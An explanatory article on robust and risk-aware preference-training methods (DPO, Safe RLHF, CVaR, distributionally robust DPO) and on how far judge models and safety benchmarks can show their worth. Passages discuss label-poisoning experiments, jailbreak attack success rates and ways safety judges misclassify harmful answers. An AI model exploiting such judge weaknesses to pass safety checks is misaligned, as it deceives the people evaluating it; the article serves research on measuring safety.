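# What judge models and academic safety benchmarks can show about robust and risk-aware alignment methods

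## What robust and risk-aware alignment methods promise, and how they are tested

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who will use it, a stage usually called alignment. Much of this training uses comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. This approach has known weaknesses. Annotators mark some pairs wrongly, later users may not share the annotators' preferences, and a model that has learned the comparisons well can still produce a dangerous answer once in a few thousand tries. Since 2023, researchers have published many "robust" or "risk-aware" variants of the training procedure, each meant to address at least one of these problems.

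Researchers usually test these methods by training a small model on a public dataset and having another model score its answers to held-out prompts. The strength of this evidence depends on what the method optimises and what the scoring model can detect.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference data consists of prompts $x$, each with two answers and a label saying which answer the annotator preferred. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Most methods assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and the chance that it wins depends only on the gap between the two scores:

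$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a win 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Nobody observes $r$ directly, so developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to the labels by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then adjust the language model, or policy, $\pi_\theta$ to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it started from:

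$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

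Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The policy that solves the RLHF problem has a closed form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that equation for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

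$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the implied reward of an answer, which is positive when the policy gives the answer more probability than the reference model does. Each training step of this method, called DPO, makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on pairs that the policy ranks contrary to their labels. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but a good policy will disagree with a wrong label, so the mislabelled pair gets a large weight. Much of the work on noisy labels starts from this weakness.

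### Harm as a separate score

A single preference label mixes helpfulness with safety, and the two can conflict: the more complete answer to a question about committing a crime is the worse one to give. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model as above. The harm rankings and safety labels together trained a cost model $C_\psi$, with this loss:

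$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C_\psi(y_w) - C_\psi(y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w C_\psi(y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l C_\psi(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the *more harmful* answer, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. The last two terms train the model to give harmful answers a cost above zero and harmless answers a cost below zero, so it can classify answers as well as rank them.

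Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as $C_\psi(y,x) \le 0$ for every prompt and every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average cost, adjustable through a constant. Very safe answers can then offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of $-3$ and one with a cost of $+20$ average $-0.7$, which satisfies a limit of zero.

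### Scoring the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure long used in finance, is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define it for a reward $Z$ in two steps. The value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$, is the threshold below which roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes fall. CVaR is the mean of everything at or below that threshold:

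$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\big]$$

Suppose a model's answers earn ten scores: $-4, 2, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9$. Their mean is 6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR is the average of the worst two scores, $(-4+2)/2 = -1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 3.6, and with $\alpha = 1$ it equals the mean. A second model with five scores of 5 and five of 6 has a lower mean, 5.5, but a higher CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, 5. A developer who compares the models by that CVaR instead of the mean will therefore pick the second.

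Two differences in convention can confuse a reader who compares papers. The first is the direction of the scale. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses costs, where high is bad, and counts $\alpha$ from the other end, so its 0.9 refers to the worst tenth. The second is whether the worst fraction is taken from the answers to each prompt or from all answers pooled together. Liu and colleagues take the worst answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. If a model always scores 8 on 99 prompts and $-50$ on the hundredth, its CVaR under this method is 7.42 at any $\alpha$, while the worst 1% of its pooled answers average $-50$.

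### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation deals with a different worry, that the data met later will not look like the training data. The method draws a ball around the training distribution $P^\circ$, containing every distribution within a chosen distance $\rho$, and trains for the worst member of the ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, D(P, P^\circ) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

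Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use the DPO loss as $\ell$. They are motivated by the case where the training population mostly favours one kind of answer and a later population favours another. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B. One policy has a loss of 0.2 on A and 0.9 on B, which averages 0.34. A second has losses of 0.35 and 0.45, which average 0.37, so ordinary training selects the first. If the mix may shift by ten percentage points towards B, the averages after that shift are 0.41 and 0.38, so robust training selects the second.

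CVaR is closely related to robust DPO. It is the worst average that reweighting the cases can produce if no case can have more than $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight. In the ten-score example, each score normally has a weight of one tenth. A fivefold increase raises that to one half, so the worst reweighting puts half the weight on $-4$ and half on 2. In practice, CVaR methods usually reweight sampled answers and their scores, while robust DPO reweights labelled training pairs.

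The promise holds only for distributions inside the ball. The researcher chooses its radius, $\rho$, and nobody knows in advance how far the eventual users will be from the annotators. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies, the error in the learned parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes sixteen times the data. This guarantee covers how well training finds the robust optimum, but not how well that optimum will perform for a particular new population. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that guarantees for the environment where people use a model have received less attention in established theory.

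### Four meanings of "robust"

In its narrowest sense, robustness means tolerating wrong labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that some labels flip at random and corrects the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also addresses only the labels, arguing that more data will not remove the uncertainty in human preferences, and treats the prompts and answers as reliable.

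Other papers use "robustness" to mean robustness to changes in prompts or preferences. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against a change in the mix of prompts, and Xu and colleagues guard against a change in preferences. Changed preferences call for nearly the opposite response to label errors, even though in both cases the training labels differ from the ones that count. A method should discount a minority of labels if they are mistakes, but give them more weight if they record the views of people who will soon be the majority.

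The CVaR methods aim at robustness to rare bad outcomes. The meaning of "risk" also varies in this literature. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use it for the danger that the policy drifts from its reference model, which may or may not harm anyone.

Finally, a method can aim for robustness to an adversary, someone who searches for inputs that make the model fail. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the wider field, treats this and robustness to natural changes in the data as separate branches.

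None of the four implies another. At best, a label-noise method recovers the model that clean labels would have produced. If that model explains how to make a poison once in ten thousand answers, or fails against a well-known jailbreak, a perfect noise-robust method will reproduce the failure. Robust DPO computes its loss on answers already in the dataset, so the loss leaves out the answers that the policy itself would write, including rare bad ones. A good CVaR over sampled prompts is little evidence of safety against an attacker, who chooses prompts instead of sampling them. If a policy fails on one prompt in a million, even the worst 1% of prompts contains almost no failures, but an attacker needs to find only one. Conversely, a model that refuses every request will resist every attempt to extract harmful instructions but will suit almost no population of users.

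Experiments offer limited support for the same conclusion. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, compared seven training methods on two small models under several kinds of shift. Dr. DPO, which *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposed as a defense against flipped labels, had the worst average rank on both models. It ranked below plain DPO, with 6.50 against 5.30 on a model with half a billion parameters and 7.00 against 4.15 on one with a billion. The best method also depended on the type of label noise. When labels were flipped at random, a method built for random flips did best. When Jian and Yang instead flipped the pairs on which the reward model was most certain, Dr. DPO did well at low rates of poisoning and their own method did well at higher ones. The fact that the ranking changed is more useful than the exact ranking, which deserves little trust because Jian and Yang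 were testing their own method against its rivals, on a benchmark they built from a dataset about emotions.

Some evidence links the different senses of robustness. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of neural networks in general, reports that resistance to small adversarial changes can serve as a proxy for resistance to some common corruptions, and provably helps against random noise. It adds that this inference fails when the measure used to build the attacks does not match the changes that occur naturally. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) cites work that found the two properties to be independent. A link between two senses of robustness therefore needs its own proof or test.

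### A typical experiment

Rafailov and colleagues supplied the template for these tests in 2023. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF), a set of 170,000 conversations with preference labels. The trained model then answered prompts from the test split, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the one annotators had preferred. The model's win rate was the share of these comparisons it won.

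The researchers also compared GPT-4's judgments with people's, using summaries of forum posts rather than the dialogues. With the better of two instructions, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67% to 85% of comparisons, depending on which models were competing. Human raters agreed with each other on 65% and 87% in the two match-ups where the researchers could measure it. The wording of the instruction affected the results. GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries over those of a rival method 47% of the time under a simple instruction and 54% under one that also asked about conciseness, while people chose them 58% of the time.

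Safety papers usually add a cost model, as an experiment by Chittepu and colleagues illustrates. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on ordinary instructions. They then trained a reward model and a cost model on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm like those in PKU-SafeRLHF. They used both to train several versions of their method, with Safe RLHF as the baseline, and had every model answer the BeaverTails test prompts. They used the same cost model to classify the answers, and it rated 97% as safe for the version aimed at CVaR, 93% for Safe RLHF, and 55% for the model before safety training. The CVaR version clearly beat Safe RLHF on the worst part of the cost distribution but had a higher average cost, so comparing only mean costs would have reversed their ranking.

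In the final test, GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, which was not used in training. The CVaR version won 28.6% of the comparisons against Safe RLHF, tied 46.5% and lost 24.9%. The win and loss rates each varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so this is at best weak evidence of an advantage.

Papers on label noise change one step by corrupting some of the training labels. In the usual version, which *CompassDPO* (2026) describes, the experimenters flip 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, leave the test split clean, and measure how quickly each method's win rate and attack success rate worsen. (The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer the judge labels harmful.) Other papers report preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the policy gives the preferred answer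 the higher implied reward. Measuring it doesn't require the policy to write any answers.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a score

Researchers rely on model graders for a practical reason. Dai and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard and found it too slow and expensive to use alone. A grader that labels answers harmful or harmless can err in two ways, and three figures describe the errors. Suppose a safety judge reads 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are really harmful:

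| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless answers | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| All answers | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags, 450 out of 9,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, 800 out of 1,250, or 64%. The harm rate based on the judge's flags is 12.5%, while the true rate is 10%.

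If a judge's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, its precision falls as models get safer, because precision also depends on how common harm is. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of answers harmful for the model that Dai and colleagues started with, and 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Given 10,000 answers with a 2.45% harm rate, the judge in the table would flag about 196 harmful answers and 488 harmless ones. Its precision would drop to 29%, and the reported harm rate would be 6.8%, nearly three times the true rate.

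Accuracy alone does not show how well a judge catches harmful answers. The judge in the table is right 93.5% of the time, but one that passed every answer unread would be right 90% of the time, with a sensitivity of zero. The cost model that Dai and colleagues built to compare their successive models classified safety correctly on 85.83% of its test data, but that figure does not show how many of its errors were harmful answers it let through.

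## The case that the standard tests are enough

A judge model can misestimate how often a model does harm and still be good enough for most papers on training methods, because most of them claim only that one method beats another. Researchers train one model with each method, using the same base model and data, and have the same judge score both models' answers. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the training objective must be the cause, since nothing else changed.

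### Everything fixed except the objective

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed this design. It compared a variant of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ during training with ten other preference-training methods on two base models of 8 billion parameters, keeping the training data, the learning rate and the procedure for generating and judging answers the same. One test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the variant won 22.7% of comparisons and plain DPO won 19.2%, after a correction for answer length. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) has nearly the same design, with nine rival methods and two small base models. It used GPT-4.1 as the only judge and gives cost as the reason.

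The argument has a simple algebraic form, which follows from a formula that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, use for noisy judges. Let $\theta$ be the win rate that people would give a model. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge picks the model's answer when people prefer it, and $q_0$ the chance that it picks the opponent's answer when people prefer that one. The win rate according to the judge is then

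$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

If methods A and B face the same opponent and the judge has the same error rates for both, the last term cancels:

$$p_A - p_B = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

A judge that is right 68% of the time, whichever verdict is correct, shrinks a true gap of 10 percentage points between two methods to a reported gap of 3.6. The gap keeps its sign as long as the judge does better than chance. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both methods, which fails if, for example, the judge is biased toward long answers and one method produces longer ones.

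Small models make such comparisons easy for other groups to repeat. Each of Qu and colleagues' training runs took at most two hours on four GPUs. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters under 72 combinations of dataset, objective and settings. Most universities could not do this with a frontier model. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) covers models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, with several values of $\beta$ and two judges.

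Easy repetition helps only if researchers do it. Qu and colleagues calculate the error bars for their HH-RLHF results from the judge's verdicts on individual prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs. That variation can be large, and was about seven percentage points in Chittepu and colleagues' comparison on HarmBench.

### What the theorem adds

Many papers on robust training also contain a proof, and one can reasonably argue that the proof provides the guarantee while the experiment illustrates it. A theorem can cover every distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution, or every rate of flipped labels below one half, which no finite test could do. The experiment then only has to show that the method still works after the approximations needed to train a real model.

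Qu and colleagues' paper illustrates this division of labour. DPO gives each training pair a weight of $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the gap between the implied rewards of the two answers. As training widens the gap, the weight shrinks. Their method adjusts $\beta$ after each batch, with a step size $\eta$, to hold $z$ near a target $z^*$. They proved that this adjustment is locally stable when $0 < \eta z^* < 2$, so for a target of 0.4 the limit is a step size of 5. In their runs on HH-RLHF, step sizes between 0.3 and 1 kept the weight close to its target, a step size of 5 produced much larger swings, and a step size of 8 failed to track the target at all. A small model is enough to check this condition because it does not depend on model size. But the proof covers only the stability of $\beta$, and the higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is an empirical finding.

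Experiments can also contradict the ranking that theory suggests. Zhang and Ranganath's analysis favours RLHF over DPO, and DPO over simply training on the preferred answers. In their experiments, RLHF fell well short of its predicted win rates because it is hard to optimise. The reduction in a run's training loss predicted its final win rate better than the choice of objective did. Experiments are therefore needed to test a method, not just to illustrate the theory, even when the theorem is correct and its assumptions about the data hold.

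### Why win rate is the measure

Zhang and Ranganath also give the best theoretical defence of win rate, the usual metric. They proved that, of the ways to score a model using only the preference data, a slightly generalised form of win rate is the only one that meets two conditions.

The first condition, preference-consistency, applies when there is one prompt, one possible answer from the model and one opposing answer. The score must then be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that annotators prefer the model's answer. The second condition, prevalence-consistency, covers mixtures. If a model answers in one style 70% of the time and in another 30%, its score must be 70% of the first style's score plus 30% of the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opposing answers.

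The proof is short. The first condition fixes the score for every single combination of prompt, answer and opposing answer. Any discrete distribution is a mixture of such combinations, so applying the second condition to prompts, answers and opponents in turn leaves only a weighted average:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

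Here $\pi_0$ is the opponent, and if $h$ leaves its input unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If annotators prefer A to the opponent's answer with probability 0.6 and prefer B to it with probability 0.2, the win rate is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$.

This rules out some popular alternatives. Preference accuracy on stored pairs doesn't measure how often the model would write either answer. Suppose A is the better answer and the reference model writes A and B equally often. A policy that writes B instead of A 10% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time both rank the pair correctly. Similarly, the DPO loss can improve while the policy shifts towards bad answers that aren't in the dataset.

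Prevalence-consistency also rules out CVaR, which makes it hard to use the theorem to defend tests of risk-aware methods. Suppose one model always scores 8 and another always scores 0. Their CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.5$ are 8 and 0, which average 4, but a model that imitates each of them half the time has a CVaR of 0. Requiring prevalence-consistency in effect means choosing to care about averages, so a developer who worries about rare disasters can accept the proof but reject that condition. Choosing $h = \log$ would penalize answers that nearly always lose, but their weight in the score would still depend on how often they occur.

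The theorem doesn't specify whose preferences $P$ describes. Zhang and Ranganath write that $P$ is "defined by the environment in which the user chooses to collect the preferences". In their experiments, they trained a judge for each dataset and used it both to relabel the training pairs and to score the results, so the preferences in training and testing matched by construction. Usually, though, crowdworkers label the training data and a commercial model grades the answers. The win rate then measures how well a method satisfies the commercial model's preferences, and human preferences only as far as the two agree.

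### How often judges and people agree

Using people instead of model judges would be expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $12 for a pool of model judges. Evaluating a single model on 805 instructions with crowdworkers cost $242. At that price, grading ten methods on two base models with three seeds each would cost about $14,500.

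People are also noisy graders. In the same study, a crowdworker matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time, and the model judges matched it 65% of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 participants compare pairs of arguments. The judge matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs, while two participants agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the judge's advantage, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion and so easier to match.

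The most influential evidence comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories and collected answers from six models. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time when both picked a winner, and two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. They also checked GPT-4 against 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, and found similar agreement.

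In that study, agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. This variation matters more for comparing training methods than the 85% figure, because two variants of DPO trained from the same base model are likely to be closely matched.

Researchers still rely on this older evidence. *Reward Auditor* (2025) calls GPT-5's judgments "highly consistent with human evaluators" and cites Zheng and colleagues among others, though their study predates GPT-5 by two years. Newer figures for single comparisons are mostly lower than 85%:

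- *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares GPT-4.1 with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Where both picked a winner, they agreed 2,298 times and disagreed 1,102 times, which is 68% agreement.
- *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) has experts comparing research plans. GPT-5-Thinking matched their majority 75.3% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet 50.0%.
- *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matched 75% of the human labels on pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. It used only 40 pairs, so the true figure could easily be 60% or 85%.

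The answers that judges compare have become better and closer in quality, so these numbers do not mean that judges have got worse. But there is little sign that judges have improved much either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested many judges the same way and found that the correlation with human scores was 0.811 for GPT-4 and 0.809 for GPT-5's chat version.

Judges do much better when an answer is simply right or wrong than when they must choose between two harmless, polite answers, where it is much less definite which is better. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), the judge saw a reference answer and matched human labels 92.67% of the time. It also agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of verdicts, which the paper takes as a sign that the choice of judge would not change the ranking of methods.

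Chen and colleagues tested the hard case, using Arena votes on three pairs of models that people rated almost equal. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, $q_0 + q_1$ ranged from 1.14 to 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. At 1.14, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 1.4. The researchers then corrected the judges' win rates using human labels for a tenth of the votes, about 40 to 50 per pair. This removed the bias, but the best corrected estimates had 90% confidence intervals 27 to 30 points wide. A few dozen human labels can therefore keep a researcher from trusting a biased win rate, but they are too few to show which of two methods is better when the methods are three points apart.

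### From single verdicts to rankings

Defenders of the standard tests reasonably reply that the judge doesn't need to be right about each pair, because errors unrelated to the method average out over hundreds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) supports this with Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark built from 16,038 human votes on 20 leading models. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, GPT-4o matched only 67.7% of individual votes on hard prompts, yet its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. A naive baseline based on answer length matched 59.8% of the votes, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, reached a correlation of 0.94 on 23 models without grading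 any of their open-ended answers. They combined a test of how well each model judges with an automatic test of how well it follows instructions.

Still, 20 models from different companies vary far more than ten ways of training one model. The best evidence on training methods comes from AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues trained models on simulated preferences and ranked them with simulated judges, then repeated the process with human preferences and human judges. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Without added outside models such as GPT-4, the correlation was 0.94, which means that one neighbouring pair among the remaining six models changed places. This strongly supports the comparative claim, but the evidence is narrow because all six models came from LLaMA 7B, the instructions were simple, and the human evaluation did not include the researchers' DPO model.

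AlpacaFarm also reports a case in which simulated judging was misleading. When the researchers replaced their varied pool of judges with a single GPT-4 prompt, for both training and evaluation, choosing the best of 1,024 sampled answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, in strong disagreement with the human results. The single prompt agreed with people about as often as the pool did, but it was too consistent to reproduce the way human noise misleads a reward model. The results therefore didn't show the point at which further optimisation makes answers worse.

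Frick and colleagues also checked whether quick tests of reward models predict human preference after training. They used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers to 8,000 prompts, trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on each set of choices, and collected 12,190 blind human votes on the results. The best predictor was a reward model's accuracy on individual human votes, especially in its weakest categories of prompt, with correlations of up to 0.80. A reward model's accuracy at ranking existing models had almost no predictive value. The result is encouraging but imprecise, because with nine models the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of several values. The experiment also used reward models for training, so it is only indirect evidence about how well judges grade responses.

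### A ranking, not a level

Even a successful ranking holds only for a particular judge and set of prompts. Qu and colleagues wanted to use Arena-Hard, another benchmark, but OpenAI had retired its original judge, so they used GPT-4.1 to judge eight models that an earlier project had trained with different preference methods. All eight scored below their starting model, which got 26.4% against 16.3% for DPO, and their order differed substantially from earlier reports. On AlpacaEval 2, most of the same methods beat their starting model comfortably.

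The human-agreement studies also concern ordinary prompts. Zheng and colleagues say their paper "largely neglects safety", and Dubois and colleagues removed toxic and unsafe questions from the real user requests they used to check their benchmark. Extending the argument to safety scores requires separate evidence that judge models recognise harm.

Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the term $1 - q_0$, but each score on its own still contains it. The safety judge in the earlier table, which reported 12.5% for a model with a true harm rate of 10%, would report 8.75% for one with a true rate of 5%. The order is right and the gap is roughly right, but the safer model looks nearly twice as harmful as it is. A judge that missed more harmful answers and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones would make the same model look safer than it is. The case for the standard tests therefore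 covers only comparisons between models. The 97% of answers that Chittepu and colleagues' cost model rated safe can help to show that their method beats Safe RLHF on those prompts, but it cannot show that the trained model is harmful only 3% of the time.

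## The case that they are not

Critics reject even the narrow claim that the standard tests can show which of two training methods is better, and they give three reasons. Some doubt that the judge model is accurate on the answers it has to grade. Others doubt that the score measures safety, even if every verdict is right. Security researchers add that robustness depends on the worst attack someone could try, which a sample of past attacks may not include.

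### Checking the judge on the answers it will grade

A judge's accuracy depends on what it reads. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers rarely check judges against new attacks and defences. Both can change how a model writes, so its answers may be unlike anything in the judge's training data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which also reports a human audit of safety judges, names three sources of this mismatch: attacks can produce garbled text, each model has its own style, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others, such as explicit violence.

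Both papers are about jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, but the argument also applies to preference training, because that training is meant to change a model's answers. Suppose one method teaches flat refusals and another teaches cautious partial answers. The same judge may grade the refusals almost perfectly but the partial answers badly. Its errors then no longer cancel when a researcher subtracts one method's score from the other's.

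*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured attack success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This can happen if the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification and have studied it since the 1950s. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) frames the problem as whether the judge's error preserves, inflates or reverses a particular reported difference.

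False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. Many attacks count as successful if the judge flags any answer in a long series. If its errors were independent, a judge with a 5% false positive rate would flag at least one of 20 harmless answers 64% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 outputs by hand and report results from several established judges. They also want larger datasets, because common ones contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Their other requests include error bars, equal budgets for competing attacks, several sampled answers per prompt, and a test of whether the model refuses harmless requests.

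Checking a hundred answers would expose a badly broken judge, but it may reveal little about the harmful answers the judge misses. A random hundred answers from the final Safe RLHF model, for example, would contain only two or three harmful ones. Researchers would have to choose the hundred deliberately and include answers that the judge had passed.

Adding more judges also protects less than it seems to. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that judges can agree closely without measuring the right thing. It says a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant property alone, and must change when a small edit alters that property. A safety judge should therefore give the same verdict on a polite and a rude version of the same poison recipe, but change its verdict if someone removes the recipe and keeps the tone.

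### What the score stands for

Even if a judge made no mistakes, its finding that a model refused more of these prompts would not by itself show that the model is safer. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for this kind of problem, because they wanted to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the property it is meant to measure.

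Several checks help show whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of the property, which for safety would include the main kinds of harm. It has predictive validity if its scores predict later behaviour. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if its scores do not simply follow something else, such as the length of the answers.

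Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so these figures describe language-model benchmarks in general.

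*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known, predefined risks and 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Safety engineers define risk by both likelihood and severity, but a pass/fail rate counts an insult and a working bomb design as one failure each. This is a particular problem for risk-aware methods, because CVaR computed on pooled pass/fail scores gives no information beyond the failure rate. For example, if 0.5% of answers fail, then half of the worst 1% fail.

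Yu and colleagues also want benchmark results weighted by how often people make each kind of request. In their example, a model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and about twice that share of hateful ones (4.9%). Users make hateful requests nearly three times as often as self-harm requests, so the estimated exposure is six times as high for hateful requests.

A single score can also mix several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines the claim that a model with a higher HarmBench score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The claim assumes that one underlying tendency to refuse drives all the results. In tests on 81 models, a statistical model with three dimensions predicted held-out results better than any with one. The three dimensions were direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted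 text. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 398 items, so a training method that improved only those by 20 percentage points would raise the overall score by about 5 points.

Precise definitions alone do not solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a researcher could define unsafe behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which would be easy to measure but useless. They also found published "harmful" prompts that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In another study, one attack counted as successful if any of 392 answers succeeded, while the attack it was compared with had only one try. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time, so the two success rates measured different things.

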